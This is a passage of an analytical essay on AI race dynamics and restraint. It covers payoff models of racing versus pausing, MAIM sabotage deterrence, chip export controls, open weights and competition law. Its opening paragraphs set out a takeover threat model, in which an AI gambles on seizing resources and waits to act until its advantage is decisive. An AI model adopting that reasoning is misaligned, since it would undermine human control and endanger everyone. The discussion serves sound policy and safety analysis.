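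A human organisation attempting a takeover also needs the help of many people. Some may object, and others may fear that a small group will turn on them once it has won. Conquest and occupation are expensive as well. Several of these reasons for restraint applied to the United States government between 1945 and 1949.

Bostrom thinks the considerations that might stop a government from suppressing its rivals might restrain an AI much less. Suppose an AI values twice the resources twice as much, without limit. It would prefer a 20 per cent chance of ten times its present resources to the certainty of keeping them, because the gamble is worth twice as much on average. If it worked through thousands of copies that all shared its goal, it would have no reluctant officers to persuade. It might also judge its chances more accurately than a government and find a way to take control with fewer resources.

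Rendall and colleagues note that the usual arguments for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble neorealism, the school of Waltz and Mearsheimer. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and a better chance of survival, so an AI could want power without any desire to rule. The objection to Mearsheimer applies here too, because an actor can want power without having good reason to try to seize it. An AI that people could shut down after a failed attempt would have reason to wait, but that reason would disappear if its advantage became decisive.

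How much of this applies depends on what the AI wants. An AI with modest goals, or with firm rules against harming people, might be at least as restrained as Truman. A ruler who staged a coup with obedient AI would also have no reluctant helpers, but would still have human fears and perhaps human scruples.

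## Whether racing for dominance serves a power's own interest

Even a state that wants to dominate its rivals, or fears that they will dominate it, may do better by holding back. A state that races to build a powerful AI takes less care over it, and would suffer along with everyone else if people lost control of the system and could no longer stop it from doing things they never intended. Self-interest might therefore restrain a race even where goodwill would not be enough. Whether it does depends largely on how bad each side thinks such a disaster would be compared with losing the race, and on what it expects the other side to do.

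### How much safety a racer gives up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

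Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all take equal care, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which costs it ε/n on average. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

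s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Adding a third team raises it to 67 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the teams less safe. If μ is 2, skill matters more than cutting corners, and two bitter enemies who know neither team's capability take full precautions. The chance of disaster rises to 33 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each also learns the other's. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a close rival does the same to stay in front. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because its rival could then draw level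 only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster.

In this model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. That is hard to accept if the disaster could kill everyone, and the conclusions change a lot when the disaster is treated as worse than such a loss.

### A game about pausing

Suppose two equally capable states must each decide whether to race or pause. If both pause, they develop AI carefully and share the benefits, which are worth 50 to each. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of the 100. The probability of a disaster is 0.10 with one racer and 0.15 with two. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each state C. The expected payoffs are then

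racing alone: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1C = 90 − 0.1C

pausing while the other races: −0.1C

both racing: 0.85 × 50 − 0.15C = 42.5 − 0.15C

| What happens | Payoff if C = 100 | Payoff if C = 600 | Payoff if C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| You race, the other pauses | 80 | 30 | −10 |
| You pause, the other races | −10 | −60 | −100 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −47.5 | −107.5 |

At C = 100 each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 80 rather than 50 if the other state pauses, and 27.5 rather than −10 if it races. Both states therefore race and get 27.5, although both would prefer the 50 from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 600 each state would rather pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma, because two states that trust each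 other to pause have no reason to race. At C = 1,000 pausing is better even if the other state races. The game changes at C = 400 and again at C = 850.

How much a state must trust its rival also depends on C. At C = 450, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to pause too. This threshold falls to 39 per cent at C = 600 and 6 per cent at C = 800. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that checks on compliance with an agreement can be far from perfect if both sides greatly prefer restraint.

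People who disagree about C therefore disagree about which game the states are playing. An official who thinks losing control would be about as bad as winning would be good will call a joint pause naive, while one who thinks it would be six times as bad will call the pause sensible, provided the rival joins in. Disagreement about the chance of disaster has nearly the same effect. If C is 1,000 but a government thinks disasters are a tenth as likely, racing alone is worth 89 to it and pausing alone −10, so it again faces a prisoner's dilemma.

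It may not help much if only one government takes the danger seriously. Suppose one government puts C at 600 and knows its rival puts C at 100. The rival will race whatever happens, so the worried government races too, and loses 47.5 by its own estimate.

### When one state is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a similar choice between unequal states. Their model has four variables:

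- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of losing control, C, is measured against a safe victory, which is worth 1.
- The uncertainty, σ, is how far luck can outweigh the capability gap.

A state that pauses is perfectly safe but slower. A state that races is faster, but has a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. When both choose the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is

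1 / (1 + exp(−gap/σ))

Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the racer's odds by b = exp(0.15/σ). If σ is 0.1, b is about 4.5, so a state that races against an equal has an 82 per cent chance of winning instead of 50. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both choose the same policy. A state then does better to pause

if its rival pauses, when C > (W/0.15) × (1 − 1/b) × q − 1

if its rival races, when C > (0.85W/0.15) × (b − 1) × q − 1

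For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below the first threshold, face a trust dilemma between the two, and pause above the second. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9, because the states fear losing less. If the uncertainty doubles instead, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

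A gap between the states makes another outcome possible, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose the gap is 0.2, C is 2, W is again 1 and σ is again 0.1. The leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced, but it prefers to pause and accept a 62 per cent chance of winning safely. The follower races because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Self-interest restrains the leader here but not the follower, so the weaker side still takes the risks of racing.

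The model does not show that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, as the paper's subtitle says. Even when both states "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, so the model is about building it carefully. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations somebody always does. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary enormously.

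They argue that a joint pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt to training the largest models, and 28 countries signed a declaration that year about catastrophic risks from AI. Both are signs of concern, but neither shows that any government puts C above the first threshold. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, point out that the Trump administration argues against regulating AI by citing the risk of falling behind. Trump's own summary was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to saying that W is 1.

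### Why winning might not pay

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premise of people who want to race, that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. But they argue that this premise implies racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected this advantage might attack before the system was finished, or steal the system, as Soviet spies stole atomic bomb secrets from the Manhattan Project. Better security against theft would give the rival more reason to attack.

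A decisive advantage also requires the new system to defeat every other military and every other AI, including AIs only slightly less advanced. Katzke and Futerman think this would take extremely fast progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. If people lost control, the state that built the system would face something stronger than its own army. Even if people kept control, the few in charge of the system could stage a coup and end the democracy that an American government had raced to protect from China.

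*Against racing to AGI* explains how speed hurts safety research. If a race halves the time between generations of AI from twelve months to six, researchers have half as long to study each generation, or use it to help with their work, before a more dangerous one arrives. Supporters of racing rightly reply that better models make better research assistants, and that nobody can fully test methods for controlling a system that does not exist yet. But a slower developer would get the same models in the same order and have longer to work with each. Testing a model for dangerous abilities also achieves little if the race keeps a developer from stopping when it finds them.

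In that paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a joint pause is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4, a joint race 2 and being left behind 0. They lower the value of a joint race to 1 because racing is dangerous, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a small lead may not let the winner dominate anyone and a rival might steal the winner's model. Racing alone is then no better than pausing together, but if the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and pausing 0. A state with any doubt that its rival will pause should therefore race.

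Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing therefore needs another premise. In a footnote, they mention the possibility that the disasters are much worse than a rival's victory, but they rely mainly on the claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. In the earlier game with C = 100, suppose a rival that sees you racing will race with probability 0.9. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 27.5 = 32.75 to you. Pausing is better if it makes the rival more than 71 per cent likely to pause too. So a state might have reason to hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would need a lot of influence over its rival. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

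### Why a state might race anyway

The simplest argument for racing is that the rival will race regardless. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to a proposed ban on superintelligence because Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to build it with more than $53 billion in investment. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

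The evidence that China's government is racing is weak. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, found that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in 2025 governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and that many of the best models were open-weight, which would be odd in a real race. But a secret programme might leave few public traces, and Alibaba's plan shows that a Chinese company can race without orders from Beijing. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could provoke China into joining one.

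A state might also race because it trusts itself more than its rival. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad will go ahead, since 10 is less than 20. But suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it built superintelligence. Holding back then carries a 2 per cent risk of loss of control and an 18 per cent risk of Chinese domination. If loss of control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination, the United States should hold back.

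Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more hopefully in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would let it slow down for safety when the danger was greatest. It could then use its strength to negotiate international safety rules. If the necessary safety work takes six months, a country that is a year ahead can stop for that long and still be in front, while a country that is two months ahead cannot.

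Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this argument some support. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level rises with its lead, because it doesn't want to cause an avoidable disaster. But a race may not produce a larger lead. If the United States would be eight months ahead without a race, and racing made its rival speed up enough to cut the lead to three months, the United States would have less time for safety. Rivals could also reduce the lead by stealing or copying the leader's technology.

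The leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration is, as it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also question Aschenbrenner's next step, in which the United States imposes safety rules on China. The United States would have to intimidate China's government or overthrow it without unacceptable losses, which is hard to do to a nuclear-armed state.

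If several states or companies could build a dangerous system, one careful leader might not be enough. Rendall and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If the most careful state won the race, as a supporter of racing might propose, it could stop the others only by dominating them.

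A selfish leader does have one good reason to help its rivals. It would suffer too if they lost control of their AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest similarly sharing methods for controlling AI. A leader might hesitate to do so if those methods also made its rivals' systems more useful.

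### Sharing a thousandfold gain

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He argued that fighting over them would make little sense, since everyone could become far better off by cooperating. A 2024 essay with the same title explains this by supposing that value rises with the logarithm of what you have. Every doubling is then worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $100 million to $200 million.

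Suppose two states have 1 each, and AI will increase their total from 2 to 2,000. They can share it equally, or one can gamble on taking everything. If the gamble fails, it falls back to 1. The base-10 logarithms of 1,000, 2,000 and 1 are 3, 3.3 and 0, so sharing is worth 3 and a gamble that succeeds with probability p is worth 3.3p. The gamble is worthwhile only if p is above

3 / 3.3 ≈ 0.91, or 91 per cent.

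If value rises in proportion to resources, a 50 per cent chance of success is enough to justify the gamble. The threshold also depends on how much AI expands total resources. If AI increased the total by only half, from 2 to 3, a state with logarithmic values would gamble if its chance of success were above 37 per cent. It would be far more cautious if the gain were a thousandfold, because it would have much more to lose by failing.

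This argument would change the pause game even for governments that dismiss the risk of losing control. If sharing is worth 50, taking everything is worth 55 instead of 100. Racing alone then brings at most 0.9 × 55 = 49.5, even if C is zero, so a state that trusts its rival to pause has no reason to race. If its rival races, it should still race when C is below about 470, so it faces a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. This holds only if pausing still leads to the thousandfold gain. If pausing meant giving up powerful AI for good, both sides would stay at 1, and Drexler's reasoning would favour going ahead.

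The argument is much weaker if states want status. A government that cares only about its share of the total gets half by sharing and all by winning, however large the total is, so it will again gamble at a 50 per cent chance of winning. The 2024 essay accepts that concern for status limits cooperation. It argues that even the poorer side could live very well in a world of abundance, which would help with people who want comfort more than rank, but accepts that the desire for power over others is still a problem.

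The risk of attack weakens the case for sharing, because a state benefits from its resources only if it can keep them. Suppose it expects a 20 per cent chance that, after an equal split, its rival will attack and reduce its resources to 1. Sharing is now worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the state will gamble on taking everything if its chance of success is above 73 per cent. The 2024 essay claims that states with unequal resources could still defend themselves, but does not show how. If they could, the chance of attack would be small and the threshold for gambling would stay near 91 per cent.

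If safety depends on relative power, as Mearsheimer argues, unequal shares create a similar difficulty. A poorer state that received 200 out of 2,000 would be 200 times as rich as before, but its rival would have nine times as much as it did to spend on weapons. The poorer state might reasonably refuse the deal despite the gain. An equal split would be safer for it, but a state already far ahead in AI might see no reason to offer one.

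Drexler's conclusion also depends on the states deciding about the whole gain at once. If the total instead doubles repeatedly, the two states have to divide each increase. When each has 1,000, a state can share the next doubling and end up with 2,000, or gamble on taking all 4,000 and keep its 1,000 if it fails. Measured in doublings, sharing gains one and winning gains two, so the gamble needs only a 50 per cent chance of success to match sharing. Drexler says that a series of small decisions is different from one transformative choice, which is why he wants governments to understand the prospect of abundance before it arrives.

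## How rivals can restrain a leader

Even if a leader sees no advantage in holding back, its rivals may be able to restrain it by making dominance too difficult or not worth pursuing. They can form a coalition against it, threaten to disable its AI projects, refuse to sell it things it needs, or give away technology it wants to keep scarce.

### Combining against the strongest state

Scholars of international relations call it "balancing" when states arm or form alliances to check a stronger state. Kenneth Waltz expected states to balance repeatedly, because a weak state that helps the strongest one win will be at its mercy afterwards. But each state also has to judge whether the others will take part.

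Suppose a leader has a strength of 10 and four weaker states have 3 each, so they can resist it only if all four join. A state loses 2 by joining and gains 5 if the resistance succeeds, so it should join if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the other three will. If it thinks each of them is 80 per cent likely to join, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is 0.8^3, or 51 per cent, so it joins. If the leader then offers 1 to any state that takes its side, the threshold rises to 60 per cent and the same state accepts the offer. Siding with the stronger power is called bandwagoning. If there is a fifth weak state, any four can resist the leader, so each state would prefer to stay out and gain the 5 without losing the 2.

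Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, which depend on distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as strength. This would explain why western Europe and Japan sided with the United States after 1945, although it was stronger than the Soviet Union. Many of the same countries may now fear China or Russia more than an American lead in AI, and they rely on American forces for their defence.

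Some middle powers have nevertheless begun to talk about working together. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to do so, and said Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between great powers and giant cloud companies. Under more ambitious proposals, middle powers would jointly build a frontier AI laboratory, as European countries built Airbus.

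The available compute makes that hard. In May 2025 the United States and China had 90 per cent of the world's capacity in large AI clusters. If all the other countries had pooled their clusters, they would have had less than a seventh of the American capacity, or only a third if China had joined them.

Middle powers have more influence over supplies. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes machines for producing advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. Withholding the machines, chips or memory would slow the leader's next data centres but leave the existing ones running. The leader could also retaliate, for instance by withholding the American parts in ASML's machines.

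A coalition could more easily protect its members from being cut off. In the earlier example, a substitute for a foreign AI supplier cost $3 billion a year and saved an expected $1 billion. If four such countries shared one substitute, it would be worth buying, because each would pay $750 million to save an expected $1 billion.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, and would do it if necessary, rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent superiority. If every power expects this, none should try to dominate the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They think states are heading toward it anyway, and they want governments to make it more stable by discussing limits, using mild measures first, and allowing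 inspections.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but under nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also reply to several critics who doubt that the conditions for such a threat exist.

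#### Seeing what the rival is doing

A state has to know how far its rival has got. Hendrycks and Khoja think it often could find out, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and most labs have lax security. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis is less confident. Developers can't reliably predict what their own next model will do, and they can make it considerably more capable after training. A foreign government has to judge both from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible errors: missing a real breakthrough and sabotaging ordinary work.

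Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough. Spies would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where there was none. If they raise an alarm, the chance that it is real is

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 0.32, or 32 per cent.

If a state attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would be mistaken. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for nine in ten alarms to be real.

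Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects may feel more pressure to act on a doubtful report.

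#### Knowing where the line is

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because rivals would have no time to respond if the recursion took days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

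A leader could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. For instance, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads has grown quickly, and rivals would find it hard to say which further increase should trigger sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison with AI research is weaker than it looks, because everyone would know if the grid went down, and only the response would be uncertain. With AI research, the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened at all.

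Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of compute. Other countries could detect these activities more easily, but the rule would also delay useful AI, so a state would have to be very worried about superintelligence to accept it.

#### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version, and the attacker may be unable to reach enough chips to stop work. In exercises he has taken part in, players representing the United States and China slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but he has not yet seen it halt AI development. He admits that this is a small sample.

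Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) similarly object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project under threat of sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and trying to build it costs 10. If a rival threatens only to wreck the project, the state should try unless sabotage is at least 90 per cent likely to succeed. If the rival would also do damage worth 60 to the rest of the economy, whether or not the sabotage worked, a 30 per cent chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter the state. This is why Abecassis expects threats under MAIM to drift from the project towards the country, which is more dangerous.

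Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. The leader would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. If it continued despite repeated warnings, others would learn that it was set on dominance. They also think the supply of AI chips is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years.

Delay might be enough to prevent one state from pulling away. If the follower is four months behind and sabotage delays the leader by six months, the follower is now two months ahead. The former leader then has the same reason to sabotage its rival. The two could stay close for a long time while both kept building more dangerous systems. Sabotage would also have to come early, since even strong denial usually failed against an intelligence explosion in RAND's simulations.

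#### Keeping retaliation limited

The attacks most likely to stop a project are also the most likely to start a war. Governments already carry out cyberattacks on one another, but a missile strike on another country's data centres would be more likely to escalate. AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that the victim might see a limited strike as the beginning of a larger attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that such a war would happen, citing Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war is unlikely, MAIM would restrain the leader less, because the leader would have less reason to fear an attack.

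Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that support nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it needs neither, since the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never find out who was responsible. But they also say that a state can use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The warning is unclear if the victim doesn't know who attacked or mistakes the attack for an accident, but if the attacker identifies itself, the victim knows whom to retaliate against.

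Rehman and his co-authors also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as officials understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But they accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

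#### How likely MAIM is

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), puts rough numbers on the case where the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give

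0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25, or 25 per cent.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, and raising each by ten percentage points brings it to 39 per cent. Because Delaney's calculation requires attacks, it also seems to leave out the best case for MAIM, in which the United States takes the threat seriously and China never has to act. Still, a restraint that fails more often than it works is too unreliable to depend on, especially when some of the failures could end in nuclear war.

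Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather have both sides show restraint, reassure each other and make their societies more resilient. This removes much of the danger of mistaken attacks, but it also gives up the means of stopping a leader that ignores the reassurance and goes ahead.

### Refusing to sell the chips

Export controls on chips are the main form of denial that a government has tried in AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The stated purpose was to keep this technology from helping China's military. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

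The United States has since repeatedly tightened and loosened its limits on chip sales. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to stay within the first limits, but the government banned it a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most of the world, which the Trump administration cancelled in May. The Trump administration also stopped sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China in April, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December it said it would let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as though it were in a race.

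#### Whether the controls have slowed China

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on about 2,000 H800s, chips that the first version of the controls had allowed. People who think the controls have failed often cite DeepSeek because it made models close to the American ones despite them, but its success is better evidence of that gap in the rules than of what a strict ban would do. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

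A shortage of chips may also leave a country able to train frontier models but short of compute for experiments and customers. Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute, China has 15, and training a frontier model takes 5. If each country trains one, the United States has 70 units left for other uses and China has 10, so the American advantage grows from five to one to seven to one. Chinese models could do well on leaderboards while Chinese companies struggled to serve as many users or run as many experiments. Delaney similarly suggests that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States.

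None of this shows how much of the shortage the controls caused. American companies had more money to spend on data centres anyway, and nobody can know how many chips China would have bought in an open market. The controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic chip makers such as Huawei, and this may later weaken America's hold on the market. The controls have probably limited how much AI China can run without keeping its best models far behind.

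#### Restraint or suppression

So far the leader has mostly used these controls against the follower. American supporters say the controls restrain a dangerous rival before it can dominate its neighbours. In March 2023 China's president, Xi Jinping, described American policy as containment, encirclement and suppression. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the same chips can help design weapons and read hospital scans. One way to tell restraint from suppression is to ask what China could do to get the controls lifted. A ban tied to particular military uses could end if China allowed inspections, but nothing China did would satisfy a policy of keeping the largest possible lead.

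Controls can also give the follower the motive for preventive attack that Powell described, because they make it expect to fall further behind. Taiwan's chip factories increase this danger. As long as China can buy the advanced chips made there, a war that destroyed the factories would cut off a valuable supply. If controls block those purchases, China has less to lose from a war, and destroying the factories would hurt the United States more than China.

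China has shown that a follower can use denial as well. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States. Both metals are used in electronics. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many weapons. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese-owned companies. The meeting also covered tariffs and other disputes, so the rare-earth controls don't fully explain the American suspension. But this is probably the clearest case of a rival restraining the leader in the contest over AI.

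### Publishing the weights

An open-weight release restrains a leader by giving everyone else a substitute. Once a hospital has downloaded a model, no supplier, later owner or new government can take it away, so the supplier cannot use that as a threat. Open weights also let outsiders study and adapt the model, which spreads the technology faster. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many of their best models, so American labs have to compete with free products from China, their main foreign rival.

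Open-weight models are a limited check on a leader. They trail the leading models by about four months, so they do little to restrain what a leader could do with a brief but decisive advantage. Running them also requires chips, so publishing them helps countries with many data centres more than countries with few. The check lasts only while someone is willing to pay for the training.

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that people could misuse the model. A company that runs its own model can watch for people planning a cyberattack or trying to make a biological weapon, and can close their accounts. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw, the company can't recall the copies.

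Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that dangerous abilities will eventually spread because they keep getting cheaper to reproduce. She recommends using the time before then to strengthen defences. Developers partly determine how much time there is. If hospitals and power companies need a year to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find, and an open-weight model can find them after four months, the hospitals and companies are exposed for eight months. A developer that waited a year before publishing would prevent that exposure and still give everyone a free model that no supplier could withdraw. But the free model would be further behind the leader, so it would restrain the leader less.

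Openness could also make competitors less careful. Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that sharing research narrows the gap between competitors, which leaves the leader less room to slow down for safety. Supporters of open release therefore accept a higher risk of accidents and misuse in exchange for a lower risk of domination. That seems reasonable for models that help with office work, but unwise for a model that could give thousands of people the means to cause an epidemic.

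### What each restraint requires

| Restraint | What it requires | How it could lead to conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Enough states that trust one another to join and can resist the leader's offers | The leader may act before the coalition is ready |
| Threat of sabotage | Good intelligence, a recognisable line and attacks that work | A false alarm may cause an attack, and the victim may retaliate more widely |
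| Export controls | A product the target cannot replace, and cooperation from other suppliers | The target may expect to decline and have less trade to lose |
| Open release | A developer willing to publish, and users with enough chips | Close competition may reduce caution, and attackers may be hard to identify |

These restraints can also interfere with one another. A lab that fears sabotage will improve its security and may move its work to hidden sites, which makes that work harder for rivals to monitor. Weak security would keep the lab visible, but would also let thieves take the model. Export controls push the target country to build its own chip industry, which makes a refusal to sell less effective. And if American companies publish the weights of their best models, Chinese companies get models that the chip controls were supposed to stop them from training.

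A coalition of middle powers could jointly fund and maintain an open-weight model, which would protect members that have no frontier lab. The coalition would not threaten anyone's data centres, so a great power would have little reason to attack it. But it could not stop a state that was about to achieve a decisive advantage, so its members would still depend on the United States and China to restrain each other.

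## How law and agreements can restrain companies

A government has much more power over a company on its own territory than over a rival state. It can block the company's acquisitions, punish it for excluding competitors or split it up. Companies can also promise to restrain themselves, but a company that does so alone may fall behind its competitors, and a joint promise may break the law against cartels.

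### What competition law can do

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, covers cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. It does not prohibit a company from being large, or even from having a monopoly it won with a better product. An authority has to prove more than size, and stronger measures usually take more proof and time.

| Measure | What the authority must show | How long it tends to take |
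|---|---|---|
| Blocking a merger | The merger is likely to reduce competition substantially | Months, or more than a year if the companies fight |
| Punishing exclusion | The company dominates a defined market and used improper means to keep rivals out | Several years |
| Requiring access, or products that work with competitors' | In the United States, usually a proven violation; in Europe and Britain, sometimes only that the company meets the test for special rules | Years through the courts, often under two years with special rules |
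| Separating businesses | A serious violation that milder remedies would not cure | Up to a decade |

Blocking a merger is the quickest way to restrain a company because the authority can act before the deal closes. In September 2020 Nvidia announced that it would buy Arm, whose chip designs are in nearly every smartphone. Nvidia dropped the deal in February 2022 after American, European and British authorities objected. Authorities can also block Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

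AI companies often form partnerships instead of merging, which makes merger law harder to use. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. In March 2025 it decided that it could not investigate the partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI.

Break-ups are slow and rare. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to divide itself in two, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later.

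### The Google search case

The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance of internet search. Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches, and in 2021 it paid Apple and other companies more than $26 billion to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally used these contracts to protect its monopoly.

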